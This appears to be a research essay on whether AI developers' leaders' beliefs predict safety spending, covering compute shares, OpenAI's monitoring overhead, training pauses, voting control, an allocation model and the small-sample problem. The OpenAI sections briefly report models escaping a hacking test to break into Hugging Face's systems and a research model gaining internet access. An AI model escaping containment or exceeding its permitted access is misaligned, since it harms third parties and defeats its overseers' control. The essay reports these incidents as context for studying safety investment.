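The figure depends on how Anthropic sorted its own work. A Korean-language summary, Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, says an outside check would need published definitions of the categories and a rerun of the classifier on a random sample of the work. Park also reports that safety took 12 percent of the computing used for AI-led research. The share in the rest of Anthropic's research must therefore have been below 6 percent.

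Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company expects its numbers to shift if developers coordinate on slowing down. The 6 percent is thus what Anthropic gave to safety while competing with other developers, and its leaders might choose to give more if their rivals did too. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check its numbers.

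### OpenAI's 20 percent overhead

In August 2026, OpenAI said that a new monitoring system for its riskiest work added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not pass this cost on to customers.

If the monitored work uses 100 units of computing, monitoring uses another 20, which is 17 percent of the combined 120. How much monitoring adds to OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of that computing the system covers. Monitoring adds 2 percent to the total if the system covers a tenth of OpenAI's computing, and 10 percent if it covers half. It therefore doesn't follow that OpenAI gives safety three times as much as Anthropic does.

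The two companies also counted different activities. OpenAI's figure is the cost of monitoring models and includes no alignment research. Anthropic monitors its agents too, but it reports how much the monitors cover instead of what they cost. According to Park, in August 2026 the monitors covered all of the agents' actions and blocked 0.002 percent of them, and people reviewed about 50 cases a week. OpenAI's overall safety share could therefore be higher or lower than Anthropic's.

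Higher monitoring overhead does not necessarily mean better protection, either. If OpenAI's engineers halved the computing needed for the same monitoring, the overhead would fall to 10 percent with no loss of protection.

Extra spending after an incident may reflect the incident more than the leaders' caution, so the timing of OpenAI's new safeguards matters when inferring what its leaders believe. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the safeguards. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Early evidence then suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in OpenAI's safety rules. Maintenance spending at Texas City also rose in the two years before the explosion, partly because equipment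 kept breaking down.

### The 2023 pledge

OpenAI had used the 20 percent figure for a different purpose in July 2023, when it pledged to devote, over four years, that share of the computing it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The words "secured by then" make this a fixed amount of computing rather than a lasting share. Suppose OpenAI had set aside a fifth of its 2023 chips and its total computing had then doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes for a later period. After two years, the total would have been 16 times as large, and the chips set aside would have made up 1.25 percent of it.

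Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team that was promised the computing power, both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised 20 percent. We would therefore treat the pledge as a statement OpenAI's leaders made in 2023, much like a company's net-zero promise, and would not enter it in a dataset as spending.

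Proposals from outside the AI developers use still other totals to define safety's share. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That target is a share of funding, and it covers more than alignment.

### Counting people after a merger

Safety headcounts depend on how a company draws its organisation chart. In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one leader, Mia Glaese, with the new title of vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

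The merger could have helped safety by giving safety staff more influence over how models are built, or harmed it by making them spend more time meeting research deadlines. A headcount would not show which happened. Someone who spends half the week training a model and half testing it for dangerous behaviour could count as one safety researcher, half of one or none. If fewer people had "safety" in their job title after July, we would not know whether OpenAI had cut safety work or only renamed the jobs.

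### Three claims on one stock of computing

Gan, an economist, models how safety competes with a developer's other uses of computing. The model has three shares that add up to 1:

*capability research + safety research + customers = 1*

The model starts with 50 percent for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers, so any increase in safety's share must come from the other two. These starting shares are assumptions, although Gan compares them with Anthropic's figures. The model runs from the point at which AI can automate coding to the point at which it outperforms top experts, which takes 18 months if the shares don't change.

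If a company takes computing for safety research from what it uses to serve customers, they get less service now, and new capabilities arrive on the original dates. If it takes the computing from capability research, progress slows. That gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but the company also spends longer at each dangerous level of capability, and customers wait longer for better models.

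Whether taking computing from customers or from capability research causes the smaller loss depends on who uses the capability researchers' chips once their work is finished. If customers would then use more than 63.5 percent of all computing, they lose a lot from delaying that work, and taking computing from customers causes the smaller loss. Otherwise, taking it from capability research does. The answer also depends on how computing is divided at the start. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that with so much computing in research, taking it from capability research would cause the smaller loss regardless of how much customers could use later.

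The model also assumes diminishing returns to safety computing. With *s* as safety's share in percent, the speed at which researchers learn about safety, relative to the starting speed, is:

*½ + ½√(s/5)*

The first half stands for learning that needs no dedicated computing, such as studying models already in use. Doubling safety's share of computing from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. If this is roughly right, two companies' safety efforts may differ much less than their computing shares do.

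Even so, the model implies large benefits. In one scenario, customers give up enough service to raise safety's constant share to almost 15 percent. Weighting the same sacrifice toward early safety work reduces the chance that people permanently lose control of AI from 75 to 51 percent. If the chance starts at 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. The 75 percent figure and the judgement behind the assumed effect of safety research both come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers follow from the model's assumptions and are not evidence that safety research works this well.

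Safety's share of a company's computing can also fall while the amount grows. If the company's total computing doubles every six months and safety's share drops from 6 to 4 percent over a year, safety researchers end the year with about 2.7 times as much computing as they started with. A CEO who reported a large increase in safety resources and a critic who reported a one-third cut in safety's share would both be telling the truth.

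### Pauses and delays as spending in time

Developers can also give up training time for safety. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. According to Constantin, Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

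OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company says pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

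A pause leaves safety's share of research computing unchanged if the idle chips go to other capability research. If they go to customers, the share rises even though safety researchers have no more chips than before.

Gan's assumptions allow a rough conversion between time and computing. By our calculation, finishing the 18 months six weeks late is equivalent to cutting capability research from 50 to about 39 percent of computing throughout the period. But Anthropic delayed only one training run, and its smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which by the same conversion is equivalent to less than one percentage point of computing.

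Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* why such delays may achieve little. If researchers keep improving their methods while a training run waits, the improvements accumulate, and progress may jump when training resumes. The length of a delay is therefore a poor measure of how much a company has given up. It is better evidence that the company's leaders were willing to give something up, though the pauses at OpenAI also followed incidents that would have pressured almost any leader.

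### Missing companies and audited figures

We have no comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceX's xAI, although these companies may have published some. Each is, or belongs to, a company that does much more than develop AI models, so the choice of total against which to measure safety's share matters even more. Google's computing also supports search and advertising, for example, so safety could account for a tiny share of the company's computing but a respectable share of the computing used for AI research.

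To test whether leaders' beliefs predict the share of resources their companies devote to safety, a researcher would want figures from many companies over several years, all using the same definitions. The only measured share we have covers one company for one week.

Lifland proposes that developers regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. In Dean and Larsen's version, a company would log every job, convert usage on different chips to a common unit and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as something other than capability research, so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were accurate.

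Such reports would be a great improvement, but they might still be too imprecise to measure small shares. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all computing, auditors could confirm that a company had halved its capability research, but they could not reliably distinguish a company that uses 4 percent of its computing for safety from one that uses 8 percent.

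## How far the findings carry over to AI developers

Better figures on AI developers' safety spending would not show whether research on other companies can help predict it. Most of that research covers large, established companies and outcomes such as profits, debts, emissions and injuries. It carries over only if AI developers' leaders are free to act on their beliefs and safety spending responds to beliefs in roughly the way other spending does.

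### Who can overrule the leaders

Managerial discretion is the easiest condition to check, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose who holds the votes.

Elon Musk has the most secure position. SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) projected that Musk would hold about 82.4 percent of the votes after the company's public offering. Musk also owns most of the Class B shares, whose holders elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any of those shares exist. CII (2026), an association of large investors, complained about this rule in a letter to the company. Another letter, described in Fortune (2026), pointed out that Musk can be removed from his job only if he votes for it.

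Mark Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta, where he held about 61 percent of the votes in 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* lists him among the founders with extra votes per share.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has much less formal power. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns the laboratory, so Alphabet's CEO, Sundar Pichai, can overrule him on its budget. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a little over half the votes and could replace Pichai. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits them with using this power to fund decade-long bets that paid off, though at many other companies shares with extra votes have let failure persist. A researcher who measured only Hassabis's beliefs might miss those of the people who decide how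 much money DeepMind gets.

Sam Altman does not have voting control of OpenAI. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the business, a public benefit corporation that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI also agreed with state attorneys general in October 2025 on how it would be run. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked to change that agreement to make a public offering easier. OpenAI filed confidentially for an offering in June 2026 but had not decided when to hold it, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026).

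A board may find it hard to use its power to dismiss a leader. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days.

Anthropic's arrangement is the most complicated. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out a plan in which the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the directors. Once the public offering is complete, the seven co-founders will jointly hold one special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Dario Amodei, the CEO, cannot use that share alone. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Amazon and Google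 hold mainly non-voting shares.

The trust has less influence over spending than its power to elect directors suggests. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also considers the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four trustees in October 2026 were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

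A vacancy can also affect who wins a board vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October 2026. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Amodei, who could break ties as CEO. With the support of the other two directors not chosen by the trust, he could have won a vote that all three of the trust's directors opposed.

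| Developer | Leader | Who can formally overrule the leader |
|---|---|---|
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | No other shareholder |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No other shareholder |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of which the trust elects |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, which the foundation appoints |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's CEO and board, and ultimately Page and Brin |

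The research on discretion implies that leaders' beliefs should matter most at SpaceX and Meta. But a leader can have complete power over a budget and hardly look at it. Musk also runs rocket and satellite businesses, and Zuckerberg runs several social networks, so subordinates may decide how much their AI laboratories spend on safety.

Anthropic's founders will also have many more votes than their financial stake alone would carry. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that another block of 846.8 million shares is about 5 percent of the company. This implies that the seven founders together own about 10 percent, and they have pledged to give away four-fifths of it. Bozec and Di Vito linked excess votes to lower long-term investment, and their explanation is that such founders use the company for private benefit. That explanation does not fit people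 who plan to give away most of their shares. It could fit SpaceX or Meta better, but nobody has tested it on AI safety spending.

### Auditors and minimum standards

In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The commitments are voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

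The companies have since agreed to some dates, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance.

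An auditor can embarrass a leader by reporting a failure, but Musk and Zuckerberg would still have voting control of their companies. The minimum standards could restrict leaders more. Suppose four leaders would choose to spend 2, 4, 6 and 8 percent of their companies' computing on safety, and the standards effectively require at least 4 percent. Only the first leader has to spend more. The variance between the companies falls by 45 percent, which leaves less variation for the leaders' beliefs to explain. After the financial crisis, tighter regulation similarly weakened the link between bank CEOs' overconfidence and risky lending.

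The restriction is probably slight for now, because the standards are internal and the companies have a lot of influence over what they require. That could change if the White House gives the framework legal force, which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports it is considering.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Much corporate social responsibility work is separate from what the company sells. A chemical company's community projects, for example, do not improve its chemicals. AI safety work often does improve the product, since customers want a model that follows instructions and does not delete their files.

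In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Safety researchers had helped to develop this training method, but even a leader with no fear of AI would have paid for that work. Such a leader would also have reason to pay for misuse filters, which keep a company out of trouble with its customers and governments, and for security, which protects models that are expensive to train.

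Part of any safety budget is therefore commercial, and that part depends more on the company's products and customers than on its leader's beliefs about catastrophe. Suppose commercial needs account for half of the variance in companies' safety budgets, and leaders' beliefs correlate at 0.30 with the other half. If the two halves are unrelated, beliefs correlate at only 0.21 with the whole budget.

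Executives' beliefs should have a clearer effect on spending that is unlikely to be profitable, such as research on controlling models more capable than any that exist. Di Giuli and Kostovetsky found something similar with CEOs' politics, which seemed to matter most at companies where social responsibility programs neither clearly paid for themselves nor clearly lost money. But no AI developer has published a figure for unprofitable safety work, and a developer would have a reason to describe such work as useful to shareholders.

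### Harm outside the company

Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company, so φ, the company's share of the loss in the precaution formula, is low. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $2 trillion. Then φ is at most 0.2. Suppose also that each $1 billion spent on safety removes about 5 percent of the remaining risk.

| Believed risk | Whose losses the leader counts | Spending on safety |
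|---|---|---|
| 1% | The company's | Nothing |
| 5% | The company's | $32 billion |
| 1% | Everyone's | $32 billion |

These numbers are invented, but they show why leaders' values might matter more at an AI developer than at a chemical company. Only regulation or someone's concern for other people would lead the company to spend more than its own fifth of the loss justifies. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that some people expect civil or criminal liability to keep AI companies careful. Fines and damages can do that only if the company could afford to pay for the harm and the victims would survive to sue.

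An AI leader may also have a selfish reason for caution that the head of a chemical company lacks. A leader who thinks AI could kill everyone is among the potential victims, whereas a ruptured pressure vessel doesn't endanger a CEO hundreds of miles away. This makes the leader's estimate of the risk more important, but self-interest can't replace concern for others, because the leader's own loss is one life however many other people die.

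Smaller incidents, such as the break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026, damage the developer's own reputation, so even a leader who doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe would pay to prevent more of them.

### What falling behind costs

Companies that expect to spend trillions of dollars on AI are under financial pressure not to fall behind. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of more than $7 trillion in spending over five years and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic need to keep improving their models to justify their expected valuations.

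Fast growth makes delay expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 45 percent in three months, which he considers disappointing. If a company growing at that rate falls six weeks behind and then continues to grow at the same rate, its revenue at any later date is about 16 percent lower than it would have been. For a chemical company growing by 3 percent a year, the same delay lowers revenue by about 0.3 percent. Delaying out of caution therefore costs the AI developer around 50 times as much relative to its revenue, before counting any customers who leave for a rival and never return. Injuries in American metal mines rose with metal prices, which suggests that managers do respond to this kind of pressure.

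A cautious AI developer can also achieve less on its own because its rivals add to the same risk. If five developers contribute equally to the risk of a catastrophe, one that halves its contribution lowers the total by only a tenth. An AI leader could therefore be very worried and still conclude that acting alone is nearly pointless. The head of a chemical company, by contrast, gets the full benefit of replacing the old vessels whatever other chemical companies do.

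Anthropic's recent conduct is a small test of whether competition removes executives' discretion. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read it as a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless it automated its own research. A month later, Amodei announced the training delay without waiting for anyone else. He still had discretion despite the competition, although outside forecasters expected the delay to achieve little.

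### Two responses to the same fear

A chemical company CEO who fears a rupture can do little except spend money on the vessels or shut the plant. An AI leader who fears AI could also build it first, perhaps believing that someone will build it anyway and that a careful company should be ahead of careless ones.

This reasoning dates back to at least 2015, when Altman told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later became public in a lawsuit. Both men helped found OpenAI that year. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he set up xAI the same month.

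The two responses can also occur together. Anthropic warns in its filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", yet Mowshowitz describes self-improving AI as the core of its business plan. A leader who wants to be both first and careful may raise the safety and capability budgets by the same proportion, which leaves safety's share unchanged.

If worry led half of all worried leaders to raise safety's share of the budget by 3 percentage points and the other half to lower it by 3 points to get ahead, the average effect would be zero. A researcher would find no correlation between worry and safety's share, even though worry had changed every worried leader's budget. Studies of childhood disasters have a similar problem because the disasters' effects ran in both directions.

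Leaders also worry about different things. When OpenAI announced its confidential IPO filing in June 2026, Altman argued that AI should be widely distributed rather than controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Someone who fears concentrated power may want to release models sooner. At the White House in September, Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that AI works as intended, as Open Magazine reports. Concern about public confidence is a reason to pay for audits the public can see, but not necessarily for research that few people will hear about. Amodei's training delay in November fits a fear of the technology itself.

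All three leaders had a commercial interest or a reason to please a president, so these statements are weak evidence of their private beliefs. Even if all three were sincere, a single score for "concern about AI" would combine beliefs that call for different budgets.

### Beliefs of the staff

Some of what looks like a leader's influence may come from the staff. Gupta and colleagues found that employees' politics predicted a company's social responsibility better than the CEO's did, especially in industries that depend on skilled people. Few industries depend on them more than AI. The 2023 revolt at OpenAI showed that employees could defeat a board. They were defending their CEO, but a leader who wanted to cut safety research would have to consider the risk of a similar revolt.

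Not all AI company employees agree with what they are building. Mills quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given talks to current employees. He describes "conflicted feelings" within the companies and staff who ask whether they should stop. This is one critic's impression, and people who come to such talks are probably more worried than their colleagues. Anthropic's planned share structure would also give employees a formal role through a special class of shares that can vote on certain matters.

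Recruitment can change the share of staff who work on safety even if no leader's beliefs change. Suppose two developers each have 100 researchers, ten of whom work on safety, and five safety researchers move from the first to the second. Safety's share falls to 5.3 percent at the first company and rises to 14.3 percent at the second. Jan Leike made such a move when he joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI.

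The leader may have caused the move by denying one team computing power or by making the other company attractive to worried people. The imprinting research suggests that a founder who hires staff with similar beliefs can influence a company for years. Whether the leader's beliefs or the staff's are responsible hardly matters for a forecast as long as they agree, but it matters a great deal for working out what would happen if the leader left.

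### Six companies are too few

Even with perfect measures of belief and spending, there are too few leading AI developers for the usual statistical methods. A researcher who had a belief score and safety's share of spending for every company that signed the accord would have only six companies to compare, and one of them, Nvidia, mainly sells chips.

The standard test of a correlation *r* among *n* companies uses this formula:

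*t = r·√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)*

With six companies, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 (*t* above 2.78) to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The correlations for executive characteristics in the meta-analyses are all far below that. If the true correlation is 0.30, the researcher has only about an 8 percent chance of a significant result, and any such result in the right direction would overstate the correlation at least 2.7-fold.

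A researcher would need about 85 companies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.30, and almost 800 for a correlation of 0.10, which is closer to what the meta-analyses found.

More years of data would probably add little information, because a company usually has the same leader from one year to the next, and its safety share probably changes little. Ten years of data on six companies would give 60 observations, but if the correlation between any two years at the same company were 0.9, they would contain only about as much information as seven independent observations.

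A yes-or-no measure of belief does no better. In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Musk and Zuckerberg did not sign it. Even if the three signatories' companies all gave a larger share of their spending to safety than the other two, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. Signing is also a poor measure of belief, since Musk had called for a pause in AI training two months earlier.

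None of this means that beliefs have no effect. With so few companies, a comparison could miss even a strong effect, so finding nothing would not rule one out. Researchers would probably learn more by following decisions within one company, as the investigators did at Texas City, than by comparing averages across six companies. They could look at what a leader knew and believed before a particular budget decision, and at who objected.

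### What each kind of research contributes

| Research | What carries over | What does not | Why not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO effect studies | Who is in charge can matter | The estimated size of the effect | The estimates rely on many changes of CEO, and AI developers have had very few |
| Discretion, ownership and founders | Leaders with more freedom have more scope to act on their beliefs | Founders' higher research spending | The gap is uncertain within companies, and research is not the same as safety |
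| Donations and social responsibility | Values may matter most when money is tight | The dollar difference between Democrats and Republicans | Party is a poor measure of concern about AI, and safety work can improve the product |
| Climate beliefs | Expected regulation can change conduct | An estimate of what belief in the harm itself does | Almost no study measured both that belief and spending |
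| Overconfidence | Leaders who underestimate a risk have less reason to pay for precautions | Unsold shares or options as a sign of overconfidence | Founders may keep shares for the votes |
| Early-life experience | Attitudes to risk may last for decades | A forecast for a particular leader | The effects are modest and sometimes conflict |
| Safety surveys and accident investigations | Deadlines and cost targets can defeat stated priorities, and staff may know it first | Injury rates as a measure of safety | AI has no equivalent record, and small incidents may not predict a catastrophe |
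| Meta-analyses | One characteristic seldom predicts much | The average correlations as estimates for AI | Few of the pooled companies resemble AI developers, and few measures concern beliefs about a specific danger |

The overconfidence research may be the most useful for understanding how a safety budget could go wrong, even though its main measure does not suit AI developers. Finance chiefs gave far too narrow ranges for stock market returns, even though they had decades of data on them. Nobody has any data on how often highly capable AI causes a catastrophe, so an AI leader could be just as overconfident without ever having to correct the belief.

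### The case for applying the research

Leaders' beliefs could matter most at AI developers. Founders still run most of these companies, and some of those founders cannot be outvoted. The companies are also young, so they have fewer established routines to constrain their leaders.

There is also no accepted answer to how much a developer should spend on safety. Any chemical company CEO who asks inspectors, insurers and rivals when to replace a pressure vessel will get roughly the same advice. An AI leader who asks experts how much research is needed to control a future model may get very different answers, and has to rely on personal judgement. Upper echelons theory predicts that leaders' beliefs and experiences will influence decisions most in situations like this.

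AI leaders appear to disagree with one another more than executives within a single industry usually do. Some have publicly compared the danger of AI to nuclear war, while others talk mainly about its benefits. If beliefs affect spending at all, differences this large should produce visible differences in budgets. The true correlation between beliefs and spending could then be well above the 0.10 or so typical of the meta-analyses.

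### The case against applying it

The findings are hard to apply to AI developers mainly because researchers have not established a link between executives' beliefs and spending on precaution even in the companies they studied. They have mostly relied on proxies for both, and several of their results weaken in stricter comparisons.

A forecast for AI developers adds further uncertain steps. Suppose the correlation is 0.5 between a leader's public statements and private belief, 0.3 between belief and real safety effort, and 0.5 between effort and the safety share that the company discloses. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between statements and disclosed shares is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.075. An analyst who used leaders' statements to guess which of two companies disclosed the larger share would be right about 52 percent of the time.

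Anthropic is the obvious example of a company whose leaders' beliefs influenced its safety work, but it is also the clearest case of selection. Its founders left OpenAI and set up a company with safety as part of its purpose, and attracted staff and investors who accepted that. Anthropic's conduct is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if someone equally worried about AI safety took over Meta.

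There is a good case that leaders matter at AI companies, as the research finds they do elsewhere, because their voting power and the lack of agreed standards give them a lot of discretion. But a worried leader could use that discretion either to slow down or to race. For forecasting the share of its spending that a company devotes to safety, not knowing which the leader will choose is a more serious problem than the small sample.
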